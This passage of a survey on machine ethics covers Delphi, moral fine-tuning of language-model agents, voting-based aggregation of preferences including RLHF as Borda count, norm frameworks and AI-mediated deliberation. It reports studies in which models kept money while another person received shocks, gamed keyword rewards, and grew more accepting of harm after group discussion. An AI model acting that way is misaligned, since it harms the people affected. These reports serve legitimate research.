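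People disagree about whether any of this is ethics. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts what its participants would think, and that they don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They defend this approach by drawing on Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments of many cases and look for the pattern behind them. Critics doubt that ordinary respondents are competent judges. Rawls later moved to reflective equilibrium, in which principles can overrule widely shared beliefs. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the half of this method that comes from people's judgments.

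The human-rights test supports the critics on one point. If the crowd is prejudiced, a perfect prediction of its judgments is prejudiced too, and the researchers could count the denials as errors only by using a standard from outside the data. Such predictions can still help a machine avoid offending people. But Delphi answers "it's wrong" rather than "most of our respondents would call this wrong", and a user is likely to take the answer as advice. Jiang and colleagues say it isn't ready to be an authority for everyday decisions.

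### Moral rewards for language-model agents

Delphi gives opinions, but companies now use language models as agents that act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that without special training, the models often give different verdicts on the same dilemma from one attempt to the next. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that they also often fail to act morally when doing so leaves them worse off. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned models (trained existing ones further) with explicit moral goals.

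*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player 0. A selfish player does better by defecting in any single round, whatever the other does. A utilitarian reward can add the two players' points, which makes cooperating worth 2 more than defecting whether the other player cooperates (6 against 4) or defects (4 against 2). A deontological reward depends on the act itself, for instance by penalising the agent when it defects against someone who has just cooperated.

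*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) reports that rewards of this kind could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other games with simple payoff tables. According to the first author's summary of the paper, deontological training carried over better than utilitarian training across four such games.

Those games closely resemble the one used in training. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether training carries over to unrelated environments. It trained a model only on numerical games with no moral language, and harmful actions in those environments fell by up to 35%, though that was the best result and not the typical one. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, where the members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Two-player games of reciprocity,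 like the prisoner's dilemma, didn't produce it, so they seem poorly suited to teaching generally good behaviour. The difficulty of the training environment also had to match the model's ability.

A simpler alternative is to train the model on examples of the right decisions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example decisions calculated from economists' formulas, one formula for a purely self-interested player and another for a player who also gives some weight to morality. The designer sets that weight as a number, which at least makes clear how moral the agent is supposed to be.

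### Training a model to reason like a utilitarian

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used written dilemmas instead of games, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. An and Du started with 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and treated its choices as the correct answers. They kept the 171 scenarios where the three theories led to different choices, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

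One study trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each ethical theory. The model wrote four answers to each dilemma, and training favoured the ones with higher rewards. An answer earned 3 points if its choice matched the theory, lost 1 if it didn't, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2. A wrong choice could therefore still score +1 with enough keywords, though a right choice with none scored 3. The keyword reward encourages the model to use, for example, the language of deontology, whether or not reasoning about duty led to its choice.

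| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 (no improvement) |

An and Du calculate these scores by measuring how often the model's choices match each theory, then putting the three shares through a formula that makes them sum to 1 and can magnify the differences. The scores are therefore not the share of dilemmas the model got right. With one plausible setting of the formula, matching rates of 70% for virtue and 60% for each of the others would give scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, almost exactly those of the untrained model. Under the same setting, the utilitarian model's 0.964 would mean that it matched utilitarianism about 40 percentage points more often than the other theories, which is a real shift but a smaller one than the rise from 0.2 to nearly 1 suggests.

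An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test scenarios at any point in training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so someone who had to decide when to stop without looking at the test would probably have ended up with a lower score. An and Du suggest that virtue training failed because the model already leaned towards virtue. The gains carried over to new dilemmas of the same kind, with the same two-option format and answers from the same language model. This shows more than memorising, but it is little evidence of what the model would do over a series of decisions.

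### When one decision becomes many

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, tested how much such a change of format matters, though they did not train any models. They turned a laboratory experiment into text. The model can spend money to reduce the electric shocks another person receives, or keep the money and let the shocks be stronger. They ran five versions of the experiment on eleven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Two versions involved a single decision and three involved a series of decisions. The last of these three also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock.

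| Version | Average amount kept |
|---|---|
| One decision, short description | £0.36 |
| One decision, detailed description | £0.55 |
| Series of decisions | £7.28 |
| Series, with a more realistic setting | £7.31 |
| Series, with the other person's reactions | £4.86 |

Nine of the eleven models kept more money in the plain series than in the short single decision. GPT-4o kept nothing in the single decision, £8.14 in the plain series, and £3.19 when it could read about the other person's hand. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max gave up all the money in every version.

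Part of the jump may come from the wording. The single-decision versions asked "What would you choose to do?", which invites a statement of principle, while the others asked how much to spend on this trial. Whatever the cause, a model that sounds selfless in a one-off dilemma may not act selflessly over a series of decisions, and *MoralReason* tested only one-off dilemmas.

The comparison with people is less secure. Zhang and colleagues report that people kept more money as the situation became more real, whereas the models kept least when they could read about the other person's reactions. In their introduction, however, they say the original human experiment found the opposite, that people kept less when the pain was real. Their human figures come from that experiment, and they present the comparison as descriptive only.

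## Combining many people's judgments by voting

A designer who trains or programs a single agent still has to decide whose judgments it should follow when people disagree. Voting is an obvious way to settle this. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of turning individual preferences into collective decisions, offers many voting rules.

### Why an ordinary election won't do

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) named several obstacles to using voting rules from politics when groups of people and machines have to decide together. An election usually has many voters and a few candidates, while a machine may face far more options than voters. The options also share features. A robot might have to choose a combination of drug, delay, place and person to notify, and someone's preferred place may depend on the delay.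 Some preferences will also be missing or imprecise, because nobody can rank thousands of combinations and people may find some of them impossible to compare.

A group can also vote for something wrong. Greene and colleagues asked whether a system could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of one extra, "dummy" voter. In a care home with 40 other voters, they could outvote a dummy that opposed deceiving patients. A fixed constraint would prevent this, but Greene and colleagues thought principles were too complex to write as simple constraints, since some come in degrees. Instead of just counting preferences, they proposed a procedure that also checks them against values and principles, but they did not build one.

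### From individual answers to one model

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that deals with the obstacles of number, shared features and missing preferences. It predicts how people would vote on dilemmas they have never seen. Its data are 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. The system works in four steps:

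1. *Data collection.* Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. *Learning.* A program fits a preference model to each voter's answers.
3. *Summarization.* The program combines all the voters' models into one.
4. *Aggregation.* When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the combined model to predict how society would rank the options, and applies a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues intended the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

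The program describes each outcome by 23 numbers, including how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. A voter's model is linear, like those in the kidney surveys, with one weight per number. The weighted sum is the outcome's *utility* for that voter. People don't always choose the outcome with the higher utility, so the model adds random noise:

probability of choosing X over Z = Φ(utility of X − utility of Z)

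Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% if the utilities are equal, about 84% for a lead of 1 and about 98% for a lead of 2. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

The program combines the models into one by averaging their weights over all 1.3 million voters. A car has only a split second to decide, which is enough time to run one model but not a million. Averaging also has a mathematical justification, because it gives every outcome a utility as close as possible to the mean of the voters' utilities.

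### When the voting rule doesn't matter

The designer would normally have to choose a voting rule, and the choice can change the result. Suppose people in a care home vote on what the robot should do after a refusal.

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Call the doctor, explain again, accept the refusal | 60% |
| Explain again, accept the refusal, call the doctor | 40% |

Under *plurality*, the option with the most first places wins, so the robot calls the doctor. The *Copeland rule* picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes, which is also calling the doctor. *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Per 100 voters, explaining again gets 140 points and calling the doctor gets 120, so the robot explains again.

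Noothigattu and colleagues proved that such conflicts can't arise in their combined model. Their proof relies on a relation they call *swap-dominance*. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped. In the care home, calling the doctor doesn't swap-dominate explaining, because 40% rank the options "explain, accept, call" and nobody ranks them "call, accept, explain". Explaining doesn't swap-dominate calling either, because 60% rank them "call, explain, accept" and nobody ranks them "explain, call, accept".

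In the combined model, every option's utility has the same amount of noise around it. An option with a higher modelled utility therefore swap-dominates every option with a lower one. The theorem states that the option with the highest modelled utility wins, or at least ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and is also

- *neutral*, which means that it treats all options alike, and
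- *monotonic*, which means that moving an option up in people's rankings can't turn it from a winner into a loser or help a rival that was losing.

Suppose, for contradiction, that *a* swap-dominates *b* but the rule picks *b* and rejects *a*. In each of the surplus rankings that put *a* above *b*, we move *b* up to just below *a*, then move *a* down to where *b* was. Because the rule is monotonic, these changes can't make *a* win. But they produce the original set of rankings with *a* and *b* swapped throughout, so a neutral rule must now pick *a*. This contradiction shows that if the rule picks *b*, it must also pick *a*.

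Plurality, Borda count and Copeland all meet the conditions. The car therefore calculates one utility for each option and chooses the option with the highest, without having to hold a vote.

The combined model also makes Borda count and Copeland *stable*, meaning that removing a losing option doesn't change the winner. These rules aren't stable in general. If the care home ruled out accepting the refusal, the Borda count winner would change from explaining to calling the doctor, although nobody had changed their mind.

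Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended these results using two less demanding relations. Under *pairwise majority dominance*, *a* is better than *b* if at least as many people prefer *a* to *b* as the reverse. Under *position dominance*, *a* is better than *b* if at least as many people rank *a* first as rank *b* first, at least as many rank *a* first or second as rank *b* first or second, and so on down the list. Fioravanti and colleagues call a rule efficient if, whenever it picks an option, it also picks every option that dominates it.

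Several well-known rules fail the majority version of this test because majority preferences can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. But if the preferences come from a model in which dominance puts the options in a consistent order, many more rules are efficient, and they pick the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer could then defend a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules.

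That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the rules agree as a result of how the model is built. The model gives every option a single utility, which excludes cycles and most other conflicts before any voting rule is applied. Agreement among many rules on the same averaged model is therefore no more evidence about what people want than the result of one rule.

### What averaging does to the voters

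An example with three voters shows what can get lost. The car must choose between outcome X, which kills three people, none of them pedestrians crossing lawfully, and outcome Y, which kills two people, both pedestrians crossing lawfully. If we write each outcome as (lives lost, lawful pedestrians among them), X is (3, 0) and Y is (2, 2). Ann and Bob care only about how many people die, and Carol cares only about lawful pedestrians.

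| | Weights | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (−1, 0) | −3 | −2 | Y |
| Bob | (−1, 0) | −3 | −2 | Y |
| Carol | (0, −4) | 0 | −8 | X |
| Average | (−2/3, −4/3) | −2 | −4 | X |

Two of the three voters prefer Y, but the averaged model picks X. Even with noise, about 56% of individual votes would go to Y, because Ann and Bob would each choose Y about 84% of the time and Carol almost never would. The averaged model gives X a lead of 2 and predicts that X would get about 98% of votes. By the theorem, every neutral and monotonic rule accepts X in the averaged model. A majority vote among the three people would still choose Y, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only the averaged model.

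Carol wins because her weight is so large. In this model, voters get large weights by answering pairwise choices consistently. These choices don't measure how much anyone cares, so we can't defend the result by saying that Carol cares more than Ann and Bob do. Someone who applies one simple rule without exception would have more influence than someone who hesitates over hard cases, even if both care equally. A program could scale every voter's weights to the same overall size. Carol's would then become (0, −1), and X and Y would tie at −2.

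Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often averaging changes the outcome in the Moral Machine data. For 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count on rankings drawn from the individual voters' models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options, and the rate fell gradually to 95.1% with ten. Cases like Carol's therefore seem to be rare in these data. But both choices come from models, so the result doesn't show that either matches what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen.

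The models of individual voters may well be poor. Voters gave about 14 answers on average, fewer than the 23 weights the program had to estimate, so quite different sets of weights could usually fit the same person's answers. In simulations with 20 voters and ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the right collective choice among five options 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models fitted to 100 answers. With 20 features and 30 answers, the rate was 74.6%.

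Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the noise cancels out when the system combines many voters. Their simulations support this, since doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the 84.3% to 89.3%. But only random errors cancel, so adding visitors would not help if most of them misunderstood a scene in the same way.

They also point to a smaller application of the same approach, with better-informed voters. A few dozen people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, compared organizations that could receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90% of their comparisons. A care home would be closer to this case than to the Moral Machine, because it could ask everyone involved and keep asking until the models were good enough.

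### Minorities and exaggeration

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. Their simplified model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. They scale both sets of weights to the same length, so the sets can differ only in direction, and the angle between them measures how much the groups disagree. On random dilemmas, groups 90° apart disagree half the time, and groups 180° apart disagree every time.

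The share of disputed dilemmas that the minority wins equals the angle between the average and the majority's direction, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this formula gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority makes up 30% of people but always wins fewer than 30% of disputes, and it wins fewer still as the groups' views move apart. Feffer and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, which it is if fairness means winning in proportion to numbers. But the majority would win every dispute if each dilemma were put to a vote, so averaging is better for minorities than ordinary majority rule when people report their views honestly.

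Averaging protects the minority much less when people answer strategically. Suppose that the 70% majority cares only about the number of deaths, with weights (−1, 0), and the minority cares only about lawful pedestrians, with weights (0, −1). If everyone is honest, the average is (−0.7, −0.3), a compromise. The majority can instead report roughly (−0.90, +0.43), pretending to prefer hitting pedestrians who cross lawfully. The average then becomes about (−0.63, 0), which gives lawful crossing no weight, as the majority wanted.

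Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They also looked for equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. In any such equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. No equilibrium exists if the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size. For a 30% minority, there is no equilibrium once the groups are about 155° apart.

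The result assumes that groups can report weights directly and know each other's size and views. People playing a web game don't know the sizes or views of other groups, and most have no reason to lie about hypothetical car crashes. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group would not have to coordinate, but each would need to know the group sizes and which way the average leans. Strategic misreporting is easier to imagine in a care home, where a few dozen people know each other's opinions and have to live with the decision.

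They also consider other ways to combine people's weights. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying, but if people form two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the majority always wins, even if everyone is honest. The *geometric median* is the set of weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's, and people can sometimes gain by lying. *Randomized dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, and on average a 30% minority gets its way in 30% of disputes.

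The methods lead to different results for Ann, Bob and Carol.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Average of the weights | X |
| Average after scaling all weights to the same size | Tie |
| Majority vote | Y |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | Y |
| Randomized dictatorship | Y with probability 2/3, X with probability 1/3 |

Randomized dictatorship has the best formal properties here, but economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The objection is stronger if the system draws one person to set the policy for every car than if it makes a new draw for each dilemma. Even with new draws, a car that spares lawful pedestrians one day and not the next would be hard to defend to a victim's family. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and recommend also letting people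 discuss their disagreements.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchanges

Votes on car crashes are hypothetical, but hospitals already use algorithms to decide who gets a kidney. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the best set of swaps, and a committee usually sets the weights that give some patients priority. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get these weights from the public instead.

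The researchers began by asking 100 people which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not consider. People most often wanted it to consider age (80 mentions, against 10 for ignoring it), followed by health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 against 5) and general health (44 against 9). The instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated its count. Having dependents got only 18 mentions in favour, so they left it out.

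They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. They chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons. The otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank was chosen 56.1% of the time, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 43.5%.

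The algorithm turns these choices into one weight per type of patient, and uses the weights only to break ties. Suppose two patients with blood type B need the only suitable kidney. The algorithm can arrange the same number of transplants either way, so it uses the weights to choose between them. If one set of swaps saves three patients and another saves two, the algorithm always saves the three, however highly people rated the two. This limits the harm that bad weights can do, because they never reduce the number of transplants.

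Noothigattu and colleagues object to how the program uses the weights. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, but this doesn't mean that saving him is nine times as valuable to society. The size of the weights can change the result when the program adds them up. For example, the program prefers a set of swaps that saves two patients with weight 6 to one that saves patients with weights 9 and 1. If the 9 were 20, it would prefer the second set, although the patients would still rank in the same order.

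In simulations, however, Freedman and colleagues found that using priorities at all made a large difference, while the exact weights mattered little beyond the order they implied. Priorities most affected patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types, whose chances of a match rose or fell considerably with their weights. The public's views about age and drinking would therefore mostly affect people already at a disadvantage because of their blood type. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

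This method also involves less voting than the Moral Machine system. It pools everyone's comparisons to estimate a single set of weights, without modeling any individual.

### Pooled ratings in language models

Companies train language models on human ratings in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A program fits a *reward model*, which scores answers to predict these choices, and then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. The scoring usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, as in the kidney surveys, but each answer gets a single score for all raters. This treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion.

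This makes the reward model a voting rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards it can assign, the model ranks answers by Borda count. Here an answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer drawn at random. At the best fit, the model's average predicted chance that an answer wins equals this probability. The predicted chance rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

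Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a carer should do about a refusal, and the raters are split 60 to 40, as in the care home. Calling the doctor beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons, so its score is 60%. Explaining again beats calling the doctor in 40% of comparisons and beats accepting the refusal in 100%, so its score is 70%. The chatbot therefore learns to favour explaining, although 60% of the raters put calling the doctor first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of failure to follow a majority among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count, but also credits Borda count with favouring consensus.

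According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the raters' answers to a majority label for each pair. Training then follows the Copeland rule instead, and the chatbot in this example would favour calling the doctor. Reducing the answers to majority labels can therefore reverse what the model recommends, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies of an answer, which language models produce in large numbers. For example, a set of answers might contain "explain again" and three paraphrases of it, with raters evenly split between the four versions.

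| Answer | Score with three answers | Score with the paraphrases added |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 60% | 60% |
| Explain again (each version) | 70% | 58% |
| Accept the refusal | 20% | 8% |

Calling the doctor is now ranked first, although no rater has changed their mind. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. Small differences in reward can also have large effects in the final stage of training. The standard method multiplies an answer's original probability by *e* to the power of β times its reward, where a higher β gives reward more weight. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 1.6 when β is 1, and about 148 when β is 10.

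Pooling ratings can also give a different result from averaging models of individual people. If Ann, Bob and Carol were raters, about 56% of their pooled choices would favour Y, so the reward model would score Y higher, whereas the averaged model picked X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites research that similarly found that pooling people with hidden differences can lead to results very unlike those of maximizing expected utility. Neither method is a neutral summary of what people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that pooled ratings aren't neutral, and adds that direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

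This matters little when raters mostly agree. For other questions, researchers have proposed different voting rules. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and searches for a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half the time. It can handle Condorcet cycles by mixing several answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always giving the answer with the highest Borda score represents people poorly when their preferences form such a cycle, and explores methods that represent groups in proportion to their size.

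With the 60 to 40 split, Nash learning would always recommend calling the doctor, because that answer beats both of the others. A proportional method might recommend it in 60% of conversations, which is fairer to the raters but makes a carer's advice depend on chance. Unlike a car, a chatbot can also explain that people disagree and describe both views. Training by Borda count might favour such an answer, since few raters would strongly object to it. Critics complain that, for the same reason, Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

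## Governing groups by norms and discussion

A vote settles one question by choosing among options already listed. A hospital where nurses and software agents share patient records also needs standing rules about who may see what, and its staff may want to hear each other's reasons before adopting the rules. Researchers have proposed written norms to provide such rules and assisted discussion to help people exchange reasons.

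### Norms attached to roles

Munindar Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* develops a framework for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project whose members share underwater vehicles, sensors and data. The members are independent, so nobody can program them all. His framework lets each member decide by its own private policy and regulates only how members treat each other.

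In Singh's framework, a norm has five parts. The *subject* is the party it binds or entitles, and the *object* is the other party. The *context* is the organisation in which the norm holds. The *antecedent* is the condition that brings it into force, and the *consequent* is the action or result it concerns. The table gives invented hospital examples of his five types of norm.

| Type | What it means when the antecedent holds | Hospital example |
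|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject will bring about the consequent | A nurse's agent will report any drug allergy it finds to the pharmacy |
| Authorization | The subject may bring it about | A nurse may open the records of patients on her ward |
| Prohibition | The subject must not bring it about | A nurse must not pass records to outsiders |
| Sanction | The object will punish the subject by bringing it about | The hospital closes the account of a nurse who does |
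| Power | The subject can bring it about by declaring it | A manager can admit a new nurse to the system |

Norms come with roles. For example, a person needs certain qualifications to become a nurse in the system, and the role then brings privileges (authorizations and powers) and liabilities (commitments, prohibitions and exposure to sanctions).

Having a power is different from having permission to use it. In one of Singh's examples, an administrator can create accounts but must not do so without another department's approval. If she creates one anyway, the account works until someone revokes it, and she may face a sanction.

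### One norm and one breach

Suppose the hospital adopts this prohibition:

- *Subject:* a nurse, or the software agent that acts for her
- *Object:* the hospital
- *Context:* the hospital's record-sharing system
- *Antecedent:* the record comes from the system and the recipient is not a member of it
- *Consequent:* the subject passes the record to the recipient

The nurse violates the prohibition if its antecedent and consequent are both true. A separate sanction has that violation as its antecedent and the hospital expelling her from the system as its consequent.

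In Singh's design, software blocks unauthorized actions inside the system, and prohibitions backed by sanctions cover actions outside it. For example, a nurse might ask her software agent to email a patient's test results to his brother. The agent checks every action against its norms and refuses. She could still photograph the screen and send the picture from her own phone. The hospital's software can't prevent this, so the hospital has to rely on prohibiting it and punishing violations.

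A week later, the brother mentions the results to a pharmacist, whose agent records the violation. The agent can give the nurse a poor rating, complain to the hospital, or both. The hospital checks the complaint and expels her, which ends her access to every record. If she works for a staffing agency that belongs to the system, the hospital can pass the complaint to the agency, which must then discipline her or risk expulsion itself. The hospital could instead excuse her. Singh describes a researcher who breaks a publishing ban to warn people about a harmful algae bloom, and a nurse who revealed an infection to protect someone might have a similar defence.

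In Singh's paper, the organisation hears complaints, judges them and expels members, and a poor rating is one possible sanction. Yu and colleagues are therefore only partly accurate when they describe the framework as a network of trust that is built on members' reputations and doesn't rely on a central authority. A hospital would need a central authority because one disclosure can do serious harm, and it may happen before anyone has a reason to rate the nurse badly.

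### Rules for changing the rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished *primary rules*, which govern people's conduct, from *secondary rules*, which let people create, change or abolish primary ones. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argued in *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016) that a society of perfectly moral robots would need secondary rules too. Kant had written that even a nation of devils could set up a good state if they had understanding. Pagallo reversed the example, saying that even a nation of angels would need law to coordinate.

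Norms can fail even when every agent follows them. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) describes a hospital that authorizes physicians to open a patient's record once the patient consents. This works on an ordinary day. After a disaster nearby, however, patients arrive unconscious and cannot consent, so the norm doesn't authorize anyone to open their records, and the surgeon doesn't know about a patient's allergies.

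The angels may all agree that the norm has to change and still disagree about how. One might open the records to any doctor, another only to doctors the hospital can identify, and a third only to the head of the emergency department. If each acts on the version she thinks best, one will refuse requests that another considers proper. A secondary rule could settle this, for instance by letting the medical director suspend the consent requirement for 24 hours with an announcement to all members. Pagallo's argument therefore holds here, since good character doesn't give the angels a way to choose one rule among several decent ones.

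Singh's framework allows such a rule, because it defines a power as an ability to alter norms, but it doesn't settle who should get the power. Singh sets aside how norms arise, and says that the procedure for settling conflicts between members is less well defined than those for creating and enforcing norms. The director can compare her options using the method of Kafalı and colleagues, which rates a set of norms on *liveness* (whether good things such as treatment happen) and *safety* (whether bad things such as disclosures are avoided or, if they happen, someone is held to account). Letting doctors from other hospitals operate can increase liveness, but it reduces safety if the hospital can't check their credentials.

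The example shows that angels need an agreed procedure, but not that the procedure must be law. Pagallo allows that some of the rules angels need could be moral. His specifically legal argument concerns a deadlock created by strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even if they were careful. This discourages them from testing robots, and without tests, lawmakers lack the data on risk they need to write better liability rules. He recommends special zones with relaxed regulation, which Japan has used since 2003 to test robots among the public. A hospital could similarly try a new access rule on one ward before adopting it everywhere.

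### Drafting common ground

People also have to agree on what the rules should be. In the early 2000s, critics of the American system for allocating kidneys asked whether it was unfair to the elderly and whether it took urgency into account. Experts, patients and advocates took 20 years to discuss these objections and arrive at a new algorithm, which weighs ten variables, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

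Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to make such discussions faster. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. The system works on one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
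3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

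The method uses simulated and real votes to decide how to word a shared position. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This is a modest lead over the half or so expected if they had no preference. More importantly, groups disagreed less after mediated discussion but not after discussion without a mediator. The researchers found similar results in a sample chosen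 to reflect the population of the United Kingdom.

Less disagreement isn't always an improvement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Agreement can also leave a practical problem for a machine that has to act. Everyone in a care home might endorse the statement "staff should respect refusals unless the patient is in danger" because each of them imagines a different level of danger. The pill robot needs a specific level, so the residents would still have to settle on one.

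Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, turned public input into principles for a language model. A model can apply a vague principle without anyone translating it into scores or logic, but it will also apply the principle to situations the public never discussed. For example, "Respect people's choices" would have to cover both a patient who refuses a painkiller and one who refuses a heart drug, and the developer's training would largely determine how the model distinguished between them.

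*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still spend time reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would help only if language models can discuss a moral question without drifting from the views they started with.

### When language models discuss a dilemma

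*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion changes the moral judgments of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

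In *personal* dilemmas, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, all six models rated the harmful act as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings in *impersonal* dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. In personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 on average. If a model working alone rated the act above the midpoint 40% of the time, it would do so about 55% of the time after discussion.

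If three copies each approved the act 40% of the time and voted without discussion, a majority would approve it only about 35% of the time. Voting this way strengthens the copies' existing leaning, whereas here discussion moved them towards accepting harm.

People also become more utilitarian in groups, and one recent study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The explanation for the models is less clear. On a questionnaire that separates willingness to harm someone for a good end from equal concern for everyone, five of the six models became more willing to harm. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that equal concern rose across the pooled models, but in their results for individual models it rose significantly in none and fell significantly in three.

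Some of the shift might come from reconsidering a dilemma six times rather than from discussing it with others. Having a single model review its own answer over six rounds would help test this. The result still gives a hospital good reason not to assume that three agents are safer than one because they can check each other, especially if all three are copies of the same model. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend testing groups as well as single models, and adding agents whose job is to dissent.

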